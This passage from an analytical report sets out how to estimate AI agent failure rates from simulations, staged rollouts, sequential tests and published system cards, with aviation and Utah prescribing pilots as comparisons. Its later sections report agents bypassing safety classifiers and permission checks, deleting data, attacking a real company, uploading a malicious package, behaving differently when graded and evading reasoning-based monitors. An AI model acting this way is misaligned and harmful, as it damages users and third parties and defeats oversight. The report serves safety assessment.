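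This is a bigger problem for AI agents, whose work depends on files, networks and other programs that the simulator has to imitate. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the responses of these tools for OpenAI's own coding agents. When another model was asked which of two recordings was real, it initially picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original code, records of earlier tool responses and other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulation that looks real can still leave out the unusual server error that leads an agent to do something destructive.

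Realistic conversations reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. A detector classed about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. But simulation still needs a very large sample to find rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for the oversampling, but this would bring back the problem of knowing which conversations are dangerous.

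### What real operation still has to check

A simulator or a fitted tail can estimate the rate only of failures that it contains. The total also includes the failures it leaves out:

total failure rate = rate of failures the simulator contains + rate of failures it omits

Suppose a simulation finds that an agent irreversibly deletes data once in 10 million tasks, and the agent then completes 300,000 real tasks without doing so. The real tasks put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of deletions that the simulator omits, a hundred times the simulated rate. Running the same simulation for longer cannot lower that bound. To claim a total deletion rate near 1 in 10 million, the assessor would need about 30 million real tasks without a deletion, or a well-supported prior that the simulator omits nothing important.

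Milder failures let engineers test the simulator earlier. Each time one happens in real operation, they can check whether the simulator, as it was before the failure, could have produced it. If it could have produced all of the first 20, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that it covers at least 86% of such failures. If it could have produced only 17, the figure falls to about 66%. Adding the three missing failures to the simulator improves it but does not restore the 86%, because only new failures can test the improved version. A simulator that covers most mild failures may still cover fewer of the grave ones, which engineers have had fewer chances to observe and build into it.

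## Deciding when to expand, hold or pull back

An assessor can usually approve a system in stages instead of either banning it or releasing it everywhere. A company can add cars a hundred at a time, or remove human review of an agent's work for one type of task before another. Each stage adds operating experience that informs the next decision. Before the first stage, the assessor needs a rule for how large each stage may be and which results would stop or reverse the expansion.

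### How far ahead a clean record reaches

The prediction formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, which starts from a uniform prior, can set the size of the next stage. For separate runs, the chance that the next m will be clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 tasks without a failure, an agent has a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000 without one, and a 10% chance of completing the next 90,000 without one.

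If the assessor accepts a 5% chance of at least one failure in the next stage, that stage can be at most 1/19 as long as the record so far. The limit rises to 1/9 for a 10% chance and 1/4 for a 20% chance.

Expanding in small stages lets a company stop after a failure, but it does not improve the odds of completing the expansion without one. If each stage is a nineteenth as long as the record before it, each has a 95% chance of being clean, and 45 stages multiply the record tenfold. The chance that all 45 are clean is 0.95^45, or about 10%, the same as for a single tenfold jump. With the same prior, a company that releases the 90,000 tasks all at once and checks them afterwards should expect about nine failures, while one that stops at the first failure will usually have only one.

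That benefit depends on finding failures quickly. If agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and users take 30 days to notice a deletion, the agents will complete another 30,000 tasks before anyone can react. A stage shorter than 30 days would end before users noticed any deletions made during it.

### Bootstrapping confidence

Expanding in stages of a nineteenth would be very slow. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows when larger stages are justified. In "confidence bootstrapping", a little confidence permits a little operation, and a clean record from that operation supports more. The assessor has some prior confidence, P, that the system has no dangerous design faults, and assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it had them. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it uses the least favourable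 possibility for that rate.

Suppose the next stage is as long as the record so far, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have produced that record. A faulty system has the same chance, x, of completing the next stage, so the overall chance that the next stage will be clean is

(P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The next stage is likely to be clean if x is close to 0, because the record has almost ruled out a faulty system, and also if x is close to 1, because even a faulty system will probably complete it. The chance of a clean next stage is lowest between these extremes. When P is 82%, the minimum is 95%, at about x = 0.475.

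The table gives the prior confidence needed for other stages.

| Length of next stage, relative to the record | For a 90% chance of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Half | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

When the next stage is moderate in length, the failure-free record can provide much of the assessor's confidence in it. When the stage is 100 times as long as the record, the record adds little, so the assessor must have been almost as confident before seeing it as after.

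A mishap-free record supports confidence in a limited amount of further operation, and a growing fleet reaches that limit sooner. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for two years without a mishap on a controlled site, such as a mine. With 92% prior confidence, the assessor can be 95% sure of no mishaps over five times as much further operation. The same five vehicles would take ten years to reach that limit. If the company instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet at first has only about ten months before it reaches the limit. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps this time above 15 months. If a fleet's total mileage doubles every year, the limit is always about 2.6 years away, however long the record becomes.

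The main weakness is the assumption that the system may have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a simple safety monitor in a factory or mine, but not for a car on public roads. For complex systems, they suggest replacing "no faults" with a very low failure rate. This works only while the number of failures expected at that rate is negligible. If an assessor is 82% confident that an agent fails at most once in 10 million tasks, the difference between that rate and zero hardly matters over the next 30,000 tasks. Over the next million, an agent within that limit could still have a 10% chance of failing at least once.

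Bootstrapping also cannot justify the first stage, which has no operating record and rests entirely on the prior. Bishop and colleagues note two systems that passed expensive checks despite serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of such assessments going badly wrong.

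A single failure ends the calculation, because a system without faults would not have failed. Bishop and colleagues think this is the right response early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million km, it should have at most a 0.1% chance of one in its first 100,000 km. Over longer distances, even good systems fail occasionally, and the 2022 method can't distinguish an unlucky good system from a bad one, so an assessor then needs a rule that allows for some failures.

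### Checking the record repeatedly

A 95% upper confidence bound has a 5% error rate only if the length of the test is fixed in advance. Recalculating the bound each week and expanding as soon as it falls below the target raises the error rate above 5%. In the earlier fleet example, two extensions raised it to 9%.

The chance of error keeps growing the longer the assessor continues the test. If the test can run through ten failures, a system that fails at exactly the target rate has about a 16% chance of passing at some point. With no limit on the length of the test, it will eventually pass, because its recorded failure rate moves up and down by chance and the assessor acts on a lucky spell but waits out an unlucky one. An honest manager who reviews the figures every Monday and expands "when the numbers look good" is following the same rule.

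### A test that can stop at any time

Statisticians have a test designed for continuous checking, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The assessor picks an unacceptable failure rate, p, and a clearly good one, here p/10. After n units with k failures, the good rate explains the record better than the bad one by a factor of

e^(0.9np) / 10^k

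Each clean unit raises this ratio slightly, and each failure divides it by ten. To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the assessor accepts the system when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

accept when n ≥ (3.27 + 2.56k) / p

reject when n ≤ (2.56k − 3.27) / p

The system therefore passes after about 3.3/p units with no failures, and each failure raises that requirement by about 2.6/p units. One failure is never enough to reject the system, but two are if the second comes before about 1.8/p units. In the table, p is 1 failure in 100,000 tasks.

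| Failures so far | Expand after | Pull back if the latest failure came before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327,000 tasks | |
| 1 | 583,000 | |
| 2 | 839,000 | 184,000 tasks |
| 3 | 1,095,000 | 440,000 |
| 4 | 1,351,000 | 696,000 |

Between the two limits, the assessor holds the system at its present stage and keeps counting. The assessor can check the record at any time, but a failure-free record must be about 9% longer than under the rule of three.

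An agent that fails once in a million tasks passes the test about 98% of the time, after an average of 420,000 tasks. An agent that fails once in 100,000 passes about 5% of the time, and the test takes 250,000 tasks on average. A fixed-length test with similar error rates would need 630,000 tasks and allow two failures. Agents with failure rates between these two take longer to test. One that fails about once in 250,000 tasks could easily pass or fail, so the assessor should decide beforehand when to end an inconclusive test.

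The assessor can also set different probabilities for the two errors. Reducing the chance of accepting the bad system to 1% raises the amount of failure-free operation needed from 3.3/p to 5.1/p.

### What each mistake costs, and who pays

How unequal the errors should be depends on what they cost. Suppose a human review costs a company $1 per task, and an irreversible deletion does $200,000 of damage. Without the reviewer, an agent that makes such a deletion once in a million tasks causes an average of 20 cents of damage per task, and one that does so once in 100,000 causes $2. Removing the reviewer saves money on average if the chance that the company has the worse agent is below 44%. A company that paid for all the damage could therefore reasonably expand long before it was 95% sure that it had the better one.

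If customers bear nine-tenths of the damage, however, the worse agent costs the company only 20 cents per task. The company then saves money by removing the reviewer, even if it knows the agent is bad. Making the company liable for the full damage would remove this incentive, if the company can pay and customers can show what happened.

Delaying expansion can also lead to deaths. If self-driving cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers and would cover 10 billion miles a year, each year of delay would lead to about 87 additional deaths, based on RAND's benchmark fatality rate for human drivers. If they were instead twice as dangerous as human drivers, a year of early expansion would cause about 109. The two errors are similar in size, but regulators and manufacturers will usually face more blame for expanding too early, because nobody can identify the people whom earlier expansion would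 have saved.

Bishop and colleagues add that different parties may want to avoid different outcomes. A public authority may want high confidence that no accident will happen, and a manufacturer may fear that one early accident will turn the public against its product. An insurer paying compensation cares more about the number of accidents than about whether any happen at all.

### Triggers for pulling back

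A system that passes the test can still get worse later. If the assessor keeps adding to the old count after an expansion, past success can hide the deterioration. After a million tasks without a failure, the test above would reject the system only after six failures in quick succession. To decide on withdrawal, the assessor should start a new count at each expansion or count only the tasks in a recent moving window.

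One possible rule is to suspend the agent when two failures occur within 184,000 tasks of each other. If the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, it will be suspended after 219,000 tasks on average. If it fails once in a million, the rule will cause a false alarm about once in 6.9 million tasks.

Even then, the bad agent causes about two failures before the trigger stops it. If even one failure would be intolerable, the trigger has to count milder events, such as attempted deletions that a backup system blocked. The company must also be able to restore the old restrictions quickly, which is harder after it has dismissed the reviewers.

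### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators have used staged expansion of this kind for decades. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops, the crew has to reach an airport on the other, so US rules normally keep these aircraft within an hour's single-engine flying time of a suitable airport. *Extended operations*, or ETOPS, allow longer diversions. The FAA issued guidance in 1988, then criteria for 138-minute diversions in 1994 and 207-minute diversions in 2000.

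An aircraft can qualify on its service record under FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the US airworthiness rules. All aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine must first have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours between them. Their average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months must also be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants.

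| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate | Shutdowns that rate allows in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2 |

The limits get stricter because a longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail. If each engine fails independently at a rate r per hour, and a diversion lasts T hours, the chance of losing both is about 2r²T per flight hour. At the limits in the table, that is one in 100 million for a 120-minute diversion, one in about 420 million for 180 minutes and one in 1.25 billion for 240 minutes. The calculation overstates the risk by assuming every diversion is the longest allowed, but it also leaves out shared causes that would raise the risk, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines.

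The thresholds are statistically lenient because they apply to the recorded shutdown rate rather than its upper confidence bound. Two shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours would meet the strictest limit, but the 95% upper confidence bound would be 0.025 per 1,000 hours, two and a half times that limit. Even with no shutdowns, the bound would be 0.012, still above the limit.

But the regulator does not rely on the count alone. The manufacturer must list every shutdown and every loss of engine control, with its circumstances and cause. It generally has to show an effective fix for each cause, unless it cannot identify the cause, no fix is feasible or the fleet's rate is already low enough. A test flight must also show that the crew can complete a diversion with one engine off and other important systems failed. A shutdown is also a surrogate event, since an aircraft can normally land safely on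 one engine.

Strong engineering evidence can replace most of the operating record. The FAA may reduce the 250,000 hours if, for example, there is relevant experience from another aircraft. One route combines 15,000 engine-hours with design analysis and testing. Another requires no service hours on the new aircraft but adds demonstration flights. Even 15,000 hours without a shutdown gives an upper bound of 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180 minutes. The FAA is therefore relying mainly on prior evidence, although its rules don't express that evidence as a probability.

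According to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, an airline needs its own approval to fly these routes, even if the aircraft is already approved, and an airline moving from 120 to 138 minutes must train its maintenance staff, dispatchers and crews in the differences.

The same regulations limit the world fleet's shutdown rate after approval. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the limit is generally 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 180 minutes and 0.01 for longer ones. In a small fleet, chance can easily push the recorded rate over such a limit. A fleet that flies 250,000 engine-hours a year with a true rate of 0.02 would exceed the 0.02 limit in 38% of years. If its true rate were half that, it would still exceed the limit in 4% of years.

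### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is using much smaller stages for an AI system, made by Nolla Health, that prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) gives the same thresholds in prescriptions instead of patients.

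If no errors occur in 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An AI that made a harmful mistake in one prescription in 50 would still have a 13% chance of completing the 100-patient first stage without one. These records are far too short to show that a serious reaction is rarer than one in 10,000.

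Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm an error could cause. The system prescribes only topical treatments approved in advance, and only to adults with mild to moderate acne. These restrictions give more assurance against grave harm than 500 error-free prescriptions could.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as an error. According to Nolla Health, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If clinicians continued to disagree with 4% of recommendations and each disagreement counted as an error, the first stage would have about four errors and the ceiling would be about 9%. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, because two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

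The final stage will also provide less evidence per patient. If physicians sampled one prescription in ten, they would see only a tenth of the errors that patients do not notice themselves.

In January 2026, Utah began a riskier pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. For all the drugs together, no failures in 250 patients would put a ceiling of 1.2% on the failure rate, and none in 1,000 would put it at 0.3%. But 250 patients average little more than one per drug, so the first stage may not test some drugs at all.

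Utah's medical licensing board urged the state in April to suspend Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each sandbox agreement is a controlled test of safety. After five months, the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians, but that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review.

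Both kinds of mistake harm patients. Some will receive the wrong treatment if the state expands too early, and others will go without treatment if it waits, because they cannot find or afford a doctor. The company's responsibility for harm depends on its contract. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, found Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget. The later contract with Nolla Health, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

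A threshold of 100 or 500 patients sets when to review the evidence, but the rule also needs a limit on errors. Suppose the state considered one harmful error in 100 prescriptions unacceptable and one in 1,000 good. The sequential test would then allow lighter review after 327 patients with no errors, or after 583 with one error. It would restore full review if a second error occurred within the first 184 patients.

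## What the operating records of AI agents show so far

AI agents have done far more work than Utah's prescribing systems. Developers have published large samples of that work and, separately, some counts of failures. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the amount of work in which they occurred, and few publications report both for the same work.

### A million actions without a failure count

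Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify them. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

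That is about 8,000 irreversible actions, most of which were probably not mistakes, since customers presumably wanted most of those emails sent. But any irreversible mistake, such as a wrong deletion, should be among them, so reviewers could look for mistakes by checking less than a hundredth of all calls. If they found none, the 95% upper confidence bound on irreversible mistakes would be about 1 in 330,000 calls, assuming Claude had recognised every irreversible action. The bound would be per call rather than per task, because Anthropic cannot reliably link its customers' calls into whole tasks. Anthropic also cannot always tell real work from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations.

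Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more correction.

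A clean record from automatically approved sessions would be weak evidence about how agents would perform without approval on the work that people still check. Users choose which sessions to approve automatically, and they probably choose work that they consider safe.

A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Users averaged fewer than two sessions each, so correcting for repeated users would barely reduce the effective exposure. If reviewers had checked every session and found no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate would be about 1 in 130,000 sessions. Anthropic collected the sample to study who can use the tool successfully, but an assessor could use the same kind of sample to look for failures.

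### Failure counts from monitoring and tests

Developers know more about the agents their own employees use, because they can monitor those agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks turned off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds. If each task took 200 completions, a rate of 1 in 10,000 completions could mean that as many as 1 in 50 tasks included such a case.

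OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the model, and no real session set off an alert at the highest level. If the total was 20 million, the upper limit on the rate of failures at the highest level is about 1 in 6.7 million sessions, provided that the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI reported that the monitor had caught every case that employees reported separately, but this tests the monitor only on failures that people notice.

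OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both the number of failures and the number of tasks tested. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and replayed them with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, using the simulation method of Williams and colleagues. A monitor graded the results by severity. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

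The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 and Sol 73 times. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor was half as likely to catch a violation by Astra as one by Sol, the two models' true violation rates would be almost the same.

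The 34 flags also cover several kinds of failure. In the four examples OpenAI describes, Astra used a credential without permission, altered a safeguard on software releases, bypassed access controls and gave another agent excessive permissions. Someone worried about data loss would need a separate count of deletions.

Two outside organisations tested Astra in simulated environments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it difficult hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access, to see whether it would attack systems outside the exercise. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, checked whether it falsified data in a simulated research task. The table combines their counts with those from OpenAI's simulation.

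| Test | Failures | Runs | Observed rate | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, severity 3, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 54,218 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 610 |
| Coding, severity 3, GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 54,218 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Coding, severity 4, GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 54,218 | none seen | 1 in 18,000 |
| AISI, instructions do not mention the internet | 60 | 499 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 7 |
| AISI, instructions rule out the internet | 2 | 500 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 80 |
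| Apollo, ordinary instructions | 17 | 10,000 | 1 in 590 | 1 in 390 |
| Apollo, instructions explain the harm of false data | 0 | 20,000 | none seen | 1 in 6,700 |

In AISI's test, changing the instructions but not the model cut the failure rate thirtyfold. An assessor therefore has to treat the wording of instructions as an operating condition. If a company tests an agent with carefully written instructions and then lets all its employees write their own, it has changed the conditions substantially.

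The reported improvement from Sol to Astra also depends on the test. OpenAI built one exercise after its earlier models misbehaved severely in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In that exercise, Sol attacked a forbidden system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work under default instructions, the rate of unwanted outcomes fell only from 8.0% to 3.0%. OpenAI warns that Astra's result in the first test does not show that it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

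Percentages are harder to use when the number of runs isn't reported. In the office tests without those default instructions, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%, but the table doesn't include the number of runs, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate.

Failure rates can change quickly from one model to the next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives failure rates on the company's test of destructive actions of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anyone who used Opus 4.5's record to predict Mythos Preview's failure rate would greatly overestimate it. But newer models are not always better. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than the older Opus 5.

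### One deletion with several possible rates

Anthropic's published assessment of four incidents in its own security testing describes one of the best-documented cases of data loss. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It found a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise included it.

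The incident shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, including this one. After discovering a fourth elsewhere, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The rate for this incident is therefore one in 141,000 transcripts or one in 481 million, depending on which search is used to calculate it. The incident could also be counted as one failure or four, because it consisted of four runs of the same exercise that all attacked the same company.

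Most of the transcripts in both searches gave the model no opportunity to make this mistake, so neither search provides a suitable measure of exposure. A better measure would be the number of runs in which a security exercise accidentally had a live connection and a real company resembled the target. Four attacks would be a failure rate of 80% if there were five such runs, and 1% if there were 400.

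Engineers can estimate that conditional rate by recreating the situation. Anthropic did this for another of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Serious incidents of this kind may therefore have been rare mainly because the situation seldom arose. A company that made the same configuration mistake more often could have many more such incidents with the same model.

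### How agents differ from cars

Unlike self-driving cars, agents do many different jobs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so even a long record may contain little evidence about any other field. Software is also unusually easy to check, because people can run it. The research agenda in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes long tasks, agents that retain information between steps, and changes in inputs.

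Failures are also harder to define for AI agents than for vehicles. A crash is a failure whatever the passenger asked for, but a deletion may be what the user wanted. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and issued a command to delete branches from the shared remote copy. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the agent failed, and the log alone might not contain enough information to decide.

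Police and insurance records provide a human benchmark for driving, but not for the work AI agents do. Nobody collects figures on how often office workers delete the wrong data per thousand tasks. Registers of AI incidents cannot supply failure rates for agents either, because many depend on press coverage. For example, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records the release of a model and mentions no harm that it has caused. Even a complete list of harms would not give a failure rate without the number of tasks.

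A company could create its own benchmark by checking its employees' work in the same way as the agent's, but this would take a lot of checking if the employees rarely make mistakes. If they wrongly delete data once in 10,000 tasks, estimating that error rate to within 20% would require checking about 960,000 tasks.

Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem for agents than for cars. Other drivers cause crashes by mistake, but people can write web pages, emails or files with instructions meant to make an agent misbehave. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, 330 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and a real attacker would also learn from the failures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tested both models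 with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. On average, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

The failure rate from attacks is roughly the share of tasks that contain an attack multiplied by the attack's chance of success. If attacks succeed 0.21% of the time, an agent that meets one in every 10,000 tasks would fail for this reason about once in 4.8 million tasks. If one task in 100 contained an attack, it would fail about once in 48,000 tasks. An operating record from before attackers targeted the agent therefore cannot establish its failure rate afterwards.

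Copies of an agent share the same flaws, as the four runs that attacked the same company illustrate. Cars in one fleet share software too, but they usually reach an unusual road layout one at a time, whereas thousands of agents might all encounter a changed file format on the same day. Suppose such an event happens once in every 100 million tasks and makes 1,000 tasks fail together, for an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. When failures are clustered like this, the chance is about 99.7%, because the 300,000 tasks would almost certainly include none of these events.

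Finally, agents can cause harm that nobody notices for months, if ever. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, even though it had the transcript. The missed-failure correction assumes that the checker's detection rate is known, but an agent's own reasoning can lower that rate. Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated.

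### Behaviour that depends on observation

Language models, unlike a car's brakes, may behave differently when they are being inspected. They can detect signs that somebody is testing or grading them, and training may have rewarded them for pleasing the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In training runs like this one, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

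The late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain why the gap is so much larger in the late version. Continued training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it had learned about the grader.

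This result shows that a model can behave well for a reason that may no longer apply when there is no grader. For such a model, observation is an operating condition, and a fully supervised record includes no unobserved operation. The result doesn't estimate how often a released agent misbehaves, because the versions had no safety training and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested.

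Suppose an agent has completed 300,000 supervised tasks without a failure, which puts a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on its failure rate. Suppose also that it fails in 1 in 1,000 of the unsupervised tasks that it classifies as unobserved. If 5% of its future tasks fall into that group, its overall failure rate will be at least 1 in 20,000, five times the ceiling. More supervised tasks without a failure would lower the ceiling without changing the true rate.

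Models appear to notice when they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo found such reasoning in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. When OpenAI excluded the simulated tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion misses cases in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

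Operators can check for this kind of dependence by randomly sampling real tasks after the agent has finished them. The agent cannot behave differently on the sampled tasks, because it cannot know which ones will be chosen, so the sample represents all the work done under the same arrangement. An operator who removes the approval step but keeps the random checks still has the agent under some oversight.

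They can also compare unannounced samples with tasks in which the agent has clear signs of supervision. This works best for mild failures. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of supervised tasks and 2% of the others, about 1,800 tasks of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. If the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, it would take about 185,000 tasks of each kind.

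Researchers can also rerun a task with different evidence. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 incident from various points and edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore explained its behaviour poorly. In follow-up questioning, the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

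Studying a model's internal activity can reveal that it is aware of a grader even when it never mentions one in writing. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training score. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the representation affects behaviour.

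Analysis of a model's internal activity cannot yet provide a failure rate. According to Anthropic, such analysis indicates that Mythos 5 is aware when its reckless actions cross a line, but the company describes its internal evidence for the package incident as weak. An assessor can use these findings to decide whether supervised tasks should count towards the exposure, while the count itself comes from random checks of real work.

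## A worked estimate for widening an AI agent's permissions

Suppose a company maintains websites and databases for small businesses, and an AI agent does most of the work. The agent completes 2,000 tasks a day, each ending with a change to a customer's live system that an employee has to approve. At a minute each, the approvals take more than 33 hours of staff time a day, and the company wants to drop them. That would raise the agent's *permission level*, the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one.

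The company first sorts failures into three classes and sets a target rate for each. It then uses the rule of three to calculate how much failure-free operation would demonstrate each rate at 95% confidence.

| Severity | Example | Target rate per task | Clean tasks needed | Time at 2,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily reversed error | A broken page layout | 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day |
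| Recoverable data loss | A deleted table that staff restore from a backup | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days |
| Irreversible serious harm | Permanent loss of a customer's records | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 4 years |

The first class is quick to test, but the company should not require a perfect record, because even an agent with half the target error rate would usually make at least one error. If the test instead allows up to 12 errors in about 1,940 tasks, that agent has at least an 80% chance of passing, and the test still takes only a day.

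### Correcting the estimate for data loss

The 15-day estimate for recoverable data loss assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the tasks are independent. If employees and customers together notice 80% of data losses, the company needs 37,500 clean tasks, or 19 days.

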